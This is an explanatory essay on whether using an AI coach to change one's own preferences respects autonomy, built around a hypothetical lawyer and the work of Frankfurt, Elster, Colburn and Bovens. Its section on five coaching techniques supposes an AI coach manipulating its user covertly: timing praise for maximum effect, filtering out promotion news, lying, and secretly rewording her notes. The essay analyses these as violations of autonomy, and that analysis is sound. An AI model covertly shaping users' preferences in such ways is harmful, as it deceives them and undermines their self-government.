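# Using an AI coach to change one's own preferences

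## What is it to use an AI coach to change what one wants?

An AI coach is an AI system that a person uses over weeks or months to change their habits, traits or values. Often the person already has a goal, such as running ten kilometres or getting to sleep before midnight, and wants help reaching it. People can also ask a coach to change what they want, for example by making them care less about status or feel worse about small lies. Because resolve tends to fade, they can ask the coach to continue even if they later object.

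Much of the worry about AI and preferences concerns changes that nobody requested. Recommender systems, which pick the next song or video, steer what people do on a platform, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that in doing so these systems alter what people prefer. Someone who tells an AI coach to change what they want has requested the change, but how far that request resolves the worry is an open question.

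### Nadia's case

Nadia, a hypothetical lawyer, wants the next promotion at her firm. When a late meeting that would help her chances clashes with an evening at home with her children, she would rather be at the meeting, and nobody forces her to stay. But she wishes she cared less about professional rank and more about time with her children.

So she sets up an AI coach and tells it to work on what she cares about until rank matters less to her and the evenings matter more. She also tells it to ignore, for six months, any request from her to stop.

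Nadia's instruction about stopping is broader than it looks. It applies equally to a message she types at eleven at night after hearing that a rival has made partner and to a calm letter in month four explaining that she has thought it over and believes she was wrong.

### Preferences, habits, traits and values

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), an introduction to the subject for decision theorists, treat a preference as a mental state that compares two alternatives and helps to cause the choice between them. Write R for a step up in rank, C for evenings with the children, and ≻ for "wants more than". Nadia's first-order preference, meaning a preference about things or actions, is

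R ≻ C.

Her second-order preference, meaning a preference about her own preferences, is

(C ≻ R) ≻ (R ≻ C).

In words, Nadia would rather be a person who prefers the evenings than a person who prefers the rank. This is consistent with her first-order preference. Decision theory rules out strictly preferring R to C and C to R at the same time, but Nadia doesn't do that, because her first-order preference compares two things she could have and her second-order preference compares two people she could be.

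Many economists instead use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choices. In this sense, someone strictly prefers A to B if they never choose B when A is also available. A coach that nagged Nadia out of the office at six every day would then have changed her preference, even if she sat at dinner longing to be back at her desk. Nadia would probably say she had not got what she asked for, so the mental reading fits her request better.

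Nadia also needs a particular kind of change in her mental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish between changes that come from learning something about the world and fundamental changes in what someone wants. If the coach showed Nadia that partners at her firm travel for half the year, she might stop wanting the promotion because it conflicts with other things she already wanted. That change would come from new information. She has asked for rank itself to matter less to her, without her learning anything new about the job. Some theorists doubt that such fundamental change ever happens and suspect that only people's information changes. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that it sometimes happens, and Nadia's plan depends on their being right.

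Coaches work on habits, traits and values as well as preferences. A habit is something a person does on cue without deciding to, like Nadia checking her work email at the dinner table. A trait is a lasting tendency that shows up in many situations; Nadia is competitive both in court and at tennis. A value is something a person judges worth caring about, and it usually lasts longer and applies to more situations than a single preference.

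What a person wants can differ from what she values, so Nadia's request is ambiguous. She may already judge that time with her children matters more than rank, in which case the coach only has to bring her wants into line with that judgement. But she may also sincerely think rank is worth having. The coach would then have to change her mind about what matters, which is a bigger task and harder to describe as a repair.

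Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak preference about one's preferences should not override a strong first-order one, so Nadia's second-order preference should not automatically be treated as more truly hers than her ambition. They also point to preferences about how one's preferences form. Nadia might welcome long conversations about why rank came to matter to her but refuse prompts that influenced her without her noticing, even if both would leave her with the same wants.

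### Reflection as part of self-government

In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have particular desires, are central to being a person. Other animals have desires and make choices, he argued, but only humans seem to have second-order desires. A Pomona College course page defines the most important of his terms, the second-order volition, as a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act.

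Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Nadia has a second-order volition because she wants her wish for evenings at home to determine where she is at seven o'clock.

Frankfurt then compared two addicts. One hates his craving and wishes he did not act on it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he would like to act on. Only the unwilling addict can meaningfully complain that a force not his own moves him to take the drug. On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want. Nadia at her late meeting is a milder case of the unwilling addict, since she could presumably get up and go home.

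Frankfurt wrote of a person *securing* the match between will and second-order volition, and he thought that people who see the match as a happy accident rather than their own doing feel a lack of freedom. If a coach brings Nadia's wants into line, it is unclear whether the match is her own doing. The match alone is also no reason to prefer her plan, because a coach could produce it by persuading her to stop feeling bad about her ambition.

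Frankfurt was writing about free will, but Gerald Dworkin built a theory of personal autonomy on the same two-level picture. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) traces how that theory changed. In Dworkin's best-known formula, autonomous people identify with their desires, goals and values, and nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to them. He called the second condition procedural independence. Later he dropped the requirement of actual identification and described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and then accept or change them in light of higher-order ones.

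The two versions differ on whether Nadia governs herself before any coaching starts. On the earlier version, she falls short of governing herself with respect to her ambition, because she disowns it. On the later one, she may be governing herself perfectly well, because she can ask whether to keep the ambition, and hiring a coach is one way of acting on the answer. Vice objects that a capacity someone never exercises gives them no control over their life. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to Nadia, who is exercising hers. Vice also allows that people can admit with some regret that a motive is theirs and carry on without being deeply conflicted about it, so Nadia doesn't have to change herself to be self-governing.

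Autonomy is a person's self-government, either across a whole life or in some part of it. Authenticity is the property of a preference or value that makes it the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual conditions for autonomy into authenticity and competence. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. So a value can be authentically Nadia's even when she is too exhausted to think clearly and govern herself by it. She could also reason flawlessly from a value that somebody had planted in her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether an authentic value must express a "true self", and the definition used here leaves that open.

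The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires behind the action. Locking Nadia out of her email for an evening reduces her freedom during that time, while changing how much she cares about the email affects her autonomy.

A well-known difficulty with the two-level picture is that it does not explain why a judgement about one's desires should be any more one's own than the desires are. If manipulation or oppression can shape what people want, it can also shape what they want to want. Nadia's wish to be less ambitious might come from long reflection, or from colleagues who find ambition unattractive in a mother. Checking this second-order preference against a third-order one raises the same problem again, so philosophers have added conditions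 on how the reflection came about, such as Dworkin's procedural independence.

### Four requests

"Coach me" can mean at least four things, and they call for different kinds of permission.

| Request | How Nadia might put it | What differs if it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help me do what I already want | "Remind me about the school concert. I keep forgetting." | She does more of what she wanted anyway |
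| Stop me doing what I will be tempted to do | "Lock my work email after seven, even if I ask for it back." | Her options, for a while |
| Change what I want | "Make me care less about making partner." | Nadia |
| Tell me what to want | "Something is wrong with my life. What should I care about?" | Where the goal came from |

Asking the coach to stop her is precommitment, which means acting now to restrict one's later choices, make them harder or attach penalties to them. When the arrangement relies on someone else to hold firm against later protest, philosophers and doctors call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens began to sing. Asking the coach to change what she wants is closer to asking the crew to cure Ulysses of liking the song. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this deliberate shaping of one's own wants "character planning".

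A rough test of whether the coach has changed what someone wants is to switch it off. If Nadia is back in the office the following evening, the coach had only constrained her actions, but if she stays at home because she would now rather be there, it has changed her preferences.

In practice, changing what people do is hard to separate from changing what they like. Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as each causing the other, and add that people on average come to prefer activities they find easier. A coach that restricts someone's actions for long enough may therefore change what they want without being asked to. After six months of locked email, Nadia could become good at bedtime stories and fond of them, though she had asked only for a lock. Franklin and colleagues' causal diagram doesn't estimate how strong these effects are, so it supports little more than the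 possibility of such a change.

Nadia's agreement openly combines the two. She asks for a change in what she wants, then protects that change with a clause limiting what she can do about it. An ordinary email lock leaves her wants roughly as they were, so when it expires, she judges it with much the same wants she had when she set it. Under this agreement, the coach will have spent six months trying to change the wants she will use to judge it.

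Asking to be told what to want differs from the other cases, in which Nadia supplies the aim. Franklin and colleagues report that defenders of nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forbidding any of them, consider steering acceptable when it guides people given their own goals and does not change their end goals. If rank is one of Nadia's end goals, her coach will change an end goal, but it will do so to help her become a different sort of person, which she also wants. Whether the rule permits this depends on whether this second-order preference counts among her goals.

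### AI coaches in late 2026

Most coaches now on sale are more modest than Nadia's. Google took its Health Coach out of preview on May 19, 2026, and offers it worldwide as part of a paid subscription. It runs on Gemini, the company's family of AI models, and gives advice on fitness, sleep and general wellness. According to Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach*, it combines several programs. One handles the conversation, gathers context and directs the others, another retrieves and analyses data, and another supplies knowledge of fields such as fitness.

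Under Google's setup instructions, users first agree to turn the coach on. They then chat with it about their goals, starting point and possible obstacles, and receive a personalized plan. They can ask for a new plan later. In the terms above, this is mainly help with what the user already wants. Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, reported that even diehard users seem put off by the coach. An update now lets people hide it, according to TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'*.

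Nadia's AI coach tries to change her goals, and she has given up the option to quit for six months. If the coaching succeeds, she will approve of the result partly because the coach taught her to, so her approval will be weak evidence that the new values are her own. A stronger reason to call them hers is that she gave permission before the coaching began, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

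In the setup chat about goals and obstacles, Nadia may have complained only that she was tired, and the coach may have been the first to suggest that she should care less about rank. If so, does her permission for the change still count?

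## How does planning one's character differ from adapting without knowing it?

A lawyer whose firm twice passes her over for partner may find a year later that she no longer much wants the promotion. From the outside, she is hard to tell apart from Nadia after six months of successful coaching, because both prefer evenings at home and say so sincerely. Elster held that a planned change like Nadia's can serve a person's autonomy, while an unwitting one like the other lawyer's undermines it, but he had trouble saying exactly what the difference is. The difference matters for coaching because a coach could produce either kind of change.

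### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes on a high vine, declares them sour and walks off. Elster used the story against utilitarianism, here the view that a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He opens both his 1982 essay *Sour grapes* and his 1983 chapter of the same name by asking why satisfying wants should be the test of justice if the process that shaped the wants has already settled the choice. By the utilitarian standard, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them.

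Elster called adapting without knowing it "adaptive preference formation." In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton separates two objections to treating adapted wants like any others. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so a theory that judges policies by whether they satisfy wants could not help anyone choose between them. Second, it seems wrong that satisfying an adapted want is good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes. Suppose Nadia's firm never promotes anyone who leaves at six, and the parents who work there have stopped wanting promotion. A staff survey would accurately show that they are content, but this would be poor evidence that the policy is fair.

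Economists usually model a choice with two ingredients: the set F of options that a person can actually have, and a ranking ≻ of all the options, including those out of reach. The person takes whichever option in F ranks highest. As Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, points out, this way of speaking seems to imply that the ranking does not depend on F. The fox's ranking does. Write g for eating the grapes and n for going without:

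- grapes within reach: g ≻ n
- grapes out of reach: n ≻ g

Precommitment, such as Nadia's email lock, changes the options available to a person (F) but not their preferences (≻). In character planning, a person's preferences change because they decided to change them. In adaptive preference formation, a change in the available options causes the preferences to change without the person deciding on it.

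Real cases mix character planning and adaptation. Mongin discusses a soldier who restricts his own options by volunteering for the front. If he also hopes that combat will make him braver, he is using adaptation to plan his character. Nadia would be doing the same if she locked her email in the hope that she would stop missing it. But the lock could instead make her think about the partnership more than she did before. Elster also described counteradaptive preferences, which move away from what is available, as when the grass looks greener on the other side of the fence.

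Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, uses several versions of the fable to distinguish three things that a disappointed fox can change. One fox loses his taste for grapes. Another still loves ripe grapes but decides, without evidence, that these are green. La Fontaine's fox reframes grapes as food for low-lives. Our passed-over lawyer might likewise stop enjoying the work that partners do, convince herself that partners are miserable, or start to find titles vulgar. Bovens accuses only the fox who changes his beliefs of deceiving himself.

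### Why the Stoic looks different

Stoics and Buddhists also bring their wants into line with the world, but they do it deliberately. They have a second-order preference for wants that fit what life offers, and they train themselves to have such wants. Holton calls this perfectly rational character planning. Elster opened his chapter with S.-C. Kolm's remark that the fox would be a good Buddhist, except that he found peace of mind through an illusion about the grapes instead of by seeing that desire itself is an illusion.

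In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Breakey quotes the Stoic Epictetus on the purpose of such training. Epictetus argues that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master, so a person who wishes to be free should want nothing that depends on others. Nadia's project fits this reasoning, because her promotion depends on a vote of the partners.

Her position differs somewhat from the fox's because, as far as she knows, the promotion is still open to her. But she can't have both the promotion and the evenings, and her plan is a response to that limit.

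Elster noticed some outward signs that might help to distinguish a planner from someone who adapts without knowing it. Unknowing adaptation tends to change wants more than the situation requires, while a planner can aim to change them only as much as needed. People who adapt this way also tend to belittle what they can't have, whereas planners tend to place more value on what they can have. By these signs, Nadia looks more like a planner if she has begun to enjoy bedtime stories than if she sneers at everyone with a corner office.

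The signs that distinguish planning from adapting are less reliable than they look. Mongin objects that the claim about overshooting lacks a test. He adds that ordinary utility theory has trouble expressing the difference between valuing one option less and valuing another more, because its scale has no absolute zero. Suppose Nadia starts with a utility of 5 for rank and 3 for evenings. Either cutting rank to 2 or raising evenings to 6 puts evenings ahead by 1, and if those are her only two options, the results are the same under the theory. A third option whose utility has not changed would separate them. If tennis stays at 4, it comes first after she cuts rank but last after she raises evenings. To tell which change has occurred, it helps to look at how a coached person feels about the rest of her life.

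### Three lines that do not hold

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible definitions of adaptive preferences in Elster's text and argues that each misclassifies some cases.

Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with change that a person brings about through conscious strategies. Colburn replies that character planning is causal too, since planners are also subject to the laws of physics. Elster would find this hard to deny because, as Mongin notes, he accepts Donald Davidson's view that a person's reasons for acting are also causes of the action. So Nadia's reason for hiring the coach is one of the causes of whatever the coaching does to her.

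A more promising idea is that adaptation goes on unconsciously, "behind the back" of the person in Elster's phrase, while planning does not. But hunger and tiredness also produce wants without any conscious decision, and Colburn thinks an idea of autonomy that made almost every meal and every night's sleep suspect would be very austere. Most preferences probably form this way. Breakey adds that awareness comes in degrees. Elster's contrast has no obvious place for a jilted lover who burns the old photographs and tells himself to grow up, because he is consciously shaping what he wants but doing much less than a Stoic in training.

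The remaining proposed difference is in what shapes a person's preferences. Elster says that drives shape the fox's, while meta-preferences, his word for second-order preferences, shape the planner's. This fits well with Dworkin's two-level account of autonomy, and Nadia would count as a planner. Colburn gives this proposal the longest treatment and rejects it, using a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman.

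Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants not to have disobedient wants like that one. Suppose that, without her noticing, her wish to be obedient suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. A second-order preference has then shaped a first-order one, as in Nadia's plan, but hardly anyone would call this self-government. Friedman argued that the wife might be more autonomous if she acted on her dislike of washing the dishes and revised her wish to obey.

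Colburn then suggests that the wife may have come to value obedience because her society offered so little to an independent-minded woman, which would make her second-order preference itself a case of sour grapes. Whether this happens is a question for psychologists, but it makes no difference on Elster's third line, which by definition counts any preference shaped by a second-order preference as the result of character planning. Colburn also gives a contrasting example, in which someone who is always painfully hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food in order to get as much of it as possible. This still looks like character planning, even though a drive is behind it.

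Nadia's case could resemble the wife's. Suppose she had never wished to care less about rank until a senior partner told her, a week before she set up the coach, that her chances were slim. Her second-order preference would be sincere when she arrived at the setup chat, but the bad news would have produced it. A coach that checked only whether she really wanted to change would find that she did.

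### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn thinks Elster went wrong by trying to distinguish planning one's character from adapting without knowing it before saying what autonomy is. Elster defined autonomy as what remains once the bad ways of forming desires are removed, which doesn't explain why they are bad. On Colburn's account, autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself has two conditions.

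Endorsement requires that a person would judge some things to be valuable if she reflected on what to pursue in life, but she doesn't actually have to reflect. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who chooses cancer research over a musical career without ever explicitly weighing the two. Her choice still meets the requirement because she knew the alternatives and could have explained it.

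Independence requires that her reflection be free of factors that undermine the claim that she is deciding for herself. Everyone's values have influences behind them, so the difficulty is to say which influences count. Colburn's answer is covert influence, which can be set out in two parts. A factor E covertly influences a commitment if

1. E explains why the person has the commitment, and
2. E would not explain it if the person were aware of E.

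His main example, borrowed from Roger Crisp's work on advertising, is a cinema that flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film. People come in not wanting ice cream and leave wanting some. They suppose they want it because ice cream is good. If they learn about the pictures, some will find other reasons to want ice cream, and those reasons will then explain the preference. Others will disown the desire, which then becomes an unwanted craving. Either way, the pictures no longer explain a preference that the person sincerely holds as her own.

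Colburn argues that adapting without knowing it threatens autonomy because it is hard to maintain that a person made a decision herself when her own account doesn't help explain why she did it. A harpist may say he practises because playing well is worthwhile, and an outsider would normally explain his practising in much the same way. If someone brainwashed by a cult says she joined because she saw the light, an outsider's explanation would leave that out, because it has nothing to do with why she joined.

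The test handles well the cases that the three earlier distinctions got wrong. Hunger passes the test, since someone can know that an empty stomach is making her want lunch and still want lunch. The fox fails because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only ground for the belief is that they are out of reach. The test also applies to second-order preferences, as the obedient wife's case required. If Nadia can say "I probably won't make partner, so I would rather stop wanting to", she is a Stoic. If she says that rank is shallow, but would stop thinking so once she connected the thought with that conversation with the senior partner, she is adapting as the fox did, even though she is using a coach.

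Colburn claims that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is. The claim about adaptation seems too strong. Bovens imagines a friend who used to fly from New York to Boston and pitied people who took the train, until her company made her take it too. A year later she likes the train. She might explain that she had no choice, got used to it and now can't see how she put up with flying. She knows that her preference adapted to what was available, and she still has it. Colburn could reply that this is not adaptive preference formation in his sense. But then, among people whose preferences adapt to what is available, those who talk themselves into a false belief will fail his test, while many of those whose tastes simply shift will pass.

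Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient, so meeting this condition doesn't by itself establish independence. He also concedes that his solution will persuade only people who accept his account of autonomy.

### Coherence and endorsement

Another approach is to compare the preferences people end up with, regardless of how the change came about. Bovens (1992) argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves someone with a coherent preference structure and sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarizes the argument, the fox changes his attitude to a particular thing without reconsidering things of that type, whereas a planner can also adjust the reasons behind the ranking. A lawyer with sour grapes decides that this partnership isn't worth having, but she still envies a friend who makes partner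 elsewhere and still reads the league tables of law firms. If Nadia's coaching works, rank should matter less to her at the firm, at the tennis club and when her daughter's school hands out prizes.

Someone who knew Nadia well could usefully check that. David Zimmerman objected that looking at the content of preferences is a mistake and leads Bovens to overlook important kinds of adaptation. A fox who persuades himself that all grapes of that colour are sour has fully consistent preferences, but he has only deceived himself more thoroughly. Colburn agrees with Zimmerman. The objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a coach by its results, because a system that talks to someone every day for six months has plenty of time to make their preferences consistent.

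People in very bad circumstances sometimes consciously set out to get rid of the desires that make them unhappy. Zimmerman called this self-abnegation and doubted that Elster could distinguish it from character planning. Suppose Nadia's firm never promotes mothers, she knows it, and she asks the coach to help her stop minding. Nothing about this is covert, and she may well endorse it on reflection. It passes Colburn's test, yet it seems a sad use of a coach when she could go to an employment tribunal instead. Bovens sees the same danger in all skilful coping, since a grossly underpaid worker may develop simple tastes when he should take the matter up with his boss. Colburn's view allows for this, because he holds only that character planning can support autonomy, not that it always does.

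Defenders of adaptation think the suspicion of it has gone too far. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. As Breakey reports it, Bruckner's test is whether she could autonomously retain the preference, however she acquired it. Breakey supports him with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her into constant tennis practice as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her even though her love of it began with her parents' coercion.

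Breakey also argues for what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, which is dropping a desire because holding it in one's actual situation does not make one happy. A desire that is unlikely to be satisfied brings disappointment, anxiety while the outcome is in doubt, the discomfort of wanting, and conflict with other desires that could have been satisfied. Someone who drops such a desire acts sensibly, even if she is only half aware of doing so. She becomes irrational only when she moves from "it was not wise for me to want this" to "this is not worth wanting". Nadia would make that move if she began telling junior colleagues that partnership is a waste of a life.

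Amy's case is convincing, and it counts against any rule that a bad origin always spoils a preference. Bruckner's test is weaker when applied to coaching because the coach will have partly shaped Nadia's approval of the result, whereas nobody was trying to change how Bovens's train passenger would later judge trains. Colburn's test holds up better because it also depends on what produced the endorsement.

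### States that come only as by-products

By the time he wrote *Sour Grapes*, Elster thought that his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about people choosing their own characters. He wrote in the preface that there is hubris in the view that one can be master of one's soul. His reason was that some mental and social states can come about only as side effects of actions people take for other ends, because trying to produce these states prevents them. He described such states in a 1981 article and again in the chapter *States that are essentially by-products*.

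Elster's example of something we can't achieve by trying is spontaneity. Holton's preface adds sleep, at least for insomniacs, but notes that the reason is different. Trying to fall asleep fails because of how human beings work, and we might have been creatures who could do it. Trying to be spontaneous fails because of what spontaneity means, since carrying out a plan to be spontaneous is not being spontaneous.

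Elster warns against two mistakes about such states. The first is to aim at them because they are desirable, which is bound to fail. The second is to credit somebody's plan when they occur, though their occurrence suggests that nobody was trying to produce them. If Nadia is so absorbed in a board game one evening in month five that she forgets about the firm, the coach's makers should be slow to claim credit.

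Indifference to rank is probably, in part, a state of this kind. Bovens contrasts courage with self-forgetfulness, which is close to what Nadia wants. Aristotle thought that people become courageous by doing courageous things, and wanting to become courageous doesn't get in the way of that, whereas wanting to become self-forgetful makes it harder to forget oneself. In the economist Paul Seabright's reading, which Bovens follows, Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, is so preoccupied with her character that she can't attain the selflessness she admires. Similarly, someone who checks every evening how little she minds about rank is still thinking about rank. A coach that gave Nadia a weekly detachment score would make this worse, because she would want a high score.

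The other half of Nadia's plan, caring more about time with her children, looks more like courage, in that she can practise it by spending time with them. Her motive could still spoil it. Bovens sees no problem in wanting a better character because it makes the right actions easier, but does see one in wanting it for the beauty of having it. Nadia might then spend dinner admiring the mother she is becoming instead of listening to her children.

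Elster argued that commanding another person into such a state is also self-defeating. A message reading "stop caring what the partners think" would only bring the partners to mind. But he took seriously the objection that indirect techniques might work. Mongin complains that Elster never settled the matter and set conflicting examples side by side. Bovens is more hopeful. He suggests that people can bind themselves to a routine, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and then forget why they did it. Someone who joins Mother Teresa's order does selfless things all day because they need doing, and stops thinking about her original wish to improve herself. Bovens admits that this is fragile, because one part of the mind must plan while another forgets the plan. He gives the example of smug bankers in soup kitchens and acknowledges that such failures are common.

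An AI coach can keep the plan while Nadia turns up for dinner, so she doesn't have to divide her mind between the two. This seems to solve the problem when the obstacle is her own attention to the goal, as with sleep, because she started the process in January and isn't trying to do anything in June. It only partly solves the problem of spontaneity. Her laughter at a dinner can be spontaneous even though the coach put the dinner in her calendar, but having the coach script her jokes would defeat the purpose. Progress reports are a difficulty for any coach of this kind, because each one reminds her of the goal.

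It is also unclear whether a method that works only while she has forgotten it counts as covert influence. Colburn's definition doesn't say when the person has to become aware, and his examples support different answers. In another case he takes from Crisp, an advertisement sells cosmetics called Pongo Peach by linking them to the buyer's unconscious desire for adventure. If the advertisement had made the link openly, it would have been ridiculous and nobody would have bought the cosmetics, so the technique would have failed if the buyer had seen through it at the time. In the ice-cream case, Colburn also considers what happens when the audience finds out later.

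If the test applies when the preference forms, any routine that depends on Nadia not thinking about its purpose is covert. That would condemn many harmless things, including most good advice on falling asleep, and Colburn himself objects to views of autonomy that make sleep suspect. If the test is what happens when she finds out, the routine can pass. If Nadia learns in July that the Thursday dinners were part of the plan she set up in January, she can say that she had forgotten and that she came to like them. Her own explanation now includes the cause, and she likes the dinners as much as before.

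The later moment is better to use because Colburn's objection to covert influence is that it pushes aside the person's own explanation. On that reading, a method may depend on Nadia forgetting it for a while, but it fails if it depends on her never finding out.

### Five coaching techniques

The tests proposed by Elster, Colburn and Bovens apply easily to things a coach might do, though none of the three was writing about software. The table sorts five techniques by what would happen if Nadia learned how each one works.

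| Technique | What Nadia's coach does | If she learns how it works | Covert influence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open argument | Gives her reasons to care less about rank | She knew already | No, if the coach is honest |
| Scheduled practice | Books two phone-free dinners a week | She can say that the dinners grew on her | Usually not |
| Praise timed by the system | Praises her when the software predicts the most effect | The praise may or may not keep its force | Depends on her reaction |
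| Selective reminders | Mentions the school concert and omits the partners' lunch | She may go looking for what it left out | Yes, if the selection has to be secret |
| Hidden reframing | Rewords her notes so that promotion sounds like a loss | She has reason to distrust her new view | Yes |

Open argument works by making Nadia aware of something, so awareness can't undo it. It can still go wrong if the coach lies. Suppose the coach falsely tells her that most partners regret the job. She will explain her new attitude by saying that partners regret it, an outsider will explain it by the lie, and she will have to give up her explanation if she discovers the lie. Honest argument, on the other hand, may do too little. It is best at changing beliefs, but Nadia wanted rank itself to matter less. It also keeps her attention on rank, which is unhelpful if not caring about rank is partly a by-product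 of other things.

Scheduled practice is better suited to states that arise as by-products, because it gives Nadia something else to attend to. Whether it is covert depends on why it works, and Bovens describes more than one way that acting as if you like something can lead to liking it. One is exposure, since tastes tend to shift toward what is familiar. Practice can also help people discover something to like, as when a reluctant visitor to dog shows finds that she can talk to the breeders about genetics. Nadia could learn about either mechanism without harming the result.

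Preferences can also change through what the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance. In the late 1950s, Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith had people do a very boring task and then tell the next participant, actually a stooge, that it was enjoyable. Those who were paid little for saying so were more likely than the well-paid to report afterwards that they had enjoyed the task. According to Bovens, the well-paid could explain their behaviour by the money, while the others decided that they must have meant what they said. If Nadia's dinners worked like that, she would infer "I must love this" from the fact that she keeps turning up. She could no longer infer this once she remembered that she turns up because the coach put the dinners in her calendar. So the same two dinners a week could give her either a taste that is her own or a belief that depends on her overlooking why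 she goes. A coach that wrote the purpose next to each calendar entry would rely less on her overlooking it, though the purpose might distract her.

Timed praise is harder to classify. Nadia knows that the coach praises her for leaving work on time. She doesn't know that the software saves its warmest messages for nine in the evening, when she is tired and it has found her most receptive. If she found out, she might not mind, just as people don't mind learning that a good teacher chose the moment for an encouraging word. She might also feel manipulated and find her evenings less appealing. In that case, the timing had been influencing her in a way that her own account of the change could not include. Reflection alone can't settle which reaction she would have, and the answer could differ between users. Praise carries an extra risk for Nadia because she hired the coach to reduce her desire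 for approval, and rewarding her progress with approval strengthens that desire.

Each of the coach's selective reminders may be true, but Nadia doesn't see the pattern. People often remind themselves of things selectively, and Bovens thinks this can be innocent. A smoker who finds the shop shut and reflects that smoking is unhealthy is only attending to something he already knew. If Nadia has agreed that the coach will dwell on the children, and can open a list of what it left out, she is in much the same position as the smoker. If the reminders work only because she takes them for a fair picture of her week, they are covert. A coach that filtered out news of vacancies and promotions would go further. It would deliberately produce sour grapes by making her believe she had fewer options, so that her preferences adapted to them.

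It is also doubtful that such a change would last. Breakey suggests that in many of Elster's examples the desire remains, hidden by a habit of thinking only about the defects of what one can't have. When the thing suddenly becomes available, people drop the habit and admit that they wanted it all along. Months of reminders about what is wrong with partnership might only hide Nadia's desire in this way, and she would find out if the firm offered her the job.

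Hidden reframing is the clearest failure. Suppose Nadia dictates notes on her day and the coach tidies them up. Over several weeks, it changes "the promotion" to "the extra hours" and starts describing colleagues who made partner as people who missed their children's birthdays. She reads her own notes and comes to see promotion as a loss. Like the cinema audience, she believes she is responding to the thing itself. If the coach openly suggested the new description and she tried it out, that would be a kind of argument and would pass, because the reframing would not be secret.

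In a footnote, Colburn considers a complication that also applies to Nadia's agreement. Someone who has failed to change himself by open means decides to put himself in the hands of a master of covert preference change. The methods are covert, but the crucial decision to use them is not. If Nadia had asked for hidden reframing by name, her commitment to becoming less ambitious would pass the test for covert influence, but her new distaste for promotion would fail it. The test does not settle whether the earlier decision can make the later distaste her own, which is a question about permission. Nadia actually told the coach only what to change, not how, so her instruction allows all five methods.

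## How do AI coaches change people, and how well does it work?

Most coaching apps that psychologists have tested use open methods such as explanation, exercises and scheduled practice. One well-documented example is PEACH ("PErsonality coACH"), a Swiss phone app that helps people change a personality trait of their choice. It predates coaches that run on large language models, and its chatbot followed a script.

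*PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes a coaching app that uses four mechanisms taken from research on why psychotherapy works. The coach makes people aware of the gap between who they are and who they want to be, draws on their strengths, prompts them to reflect, and gets them to practise new behaviour. Reminders and feedback keep this going. Some of these steps might change what people want, but others mainly change their behaviour.

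### From seeing the gap to practising

A coach can make the gap vivid by asking people to write down the pros and cons of how they behave now and how they would like to behave. Stieger and colleagues also suggest "miracle questions", which ask people to imagine the future and the personality they want. Nadia's coach might have her describe a Tuesday evening on which rank no longer bothers her, and then last Tuesday. The exercise strengthens her wish to change, but she can see the gap clearly and still want the partnership as much as ever, and an honest list of pros and cons might even remind her why she wanted it.

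Drawing on users' strengths makes the change look feasible. Users keep a diary of what they are good at and recruit a "change team" of friends and relatives who know about the goal. Nadia prepares thoroughly for trials, so she could plan a Saturday with her children just as thoroughly. This approach helps her act on her plan but gives her no obvious reason to care less about rank.

Reflection can affect wants more directly. Users look back at their successes and failures and try to identify what triggers the behaviour they dislike. If Nadia finds that she checks her email at dinner mainly after talking to one competitive colleague, she can avoid him late in the day, which changes her behaviour but not what she wants. If she finds that she has been chasing the partnership to impress a former boss whose opinion no longer matters to her, she may want it less. But reflection could also make her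 want it more, if she discovers that she loves the work.

For practice, the coach sets small tasks and asks for if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. Nadia's might be "If it is six o'clock and nothing is due tonight, then I will leave." She decides in advance, so at six she only has to notice the time.

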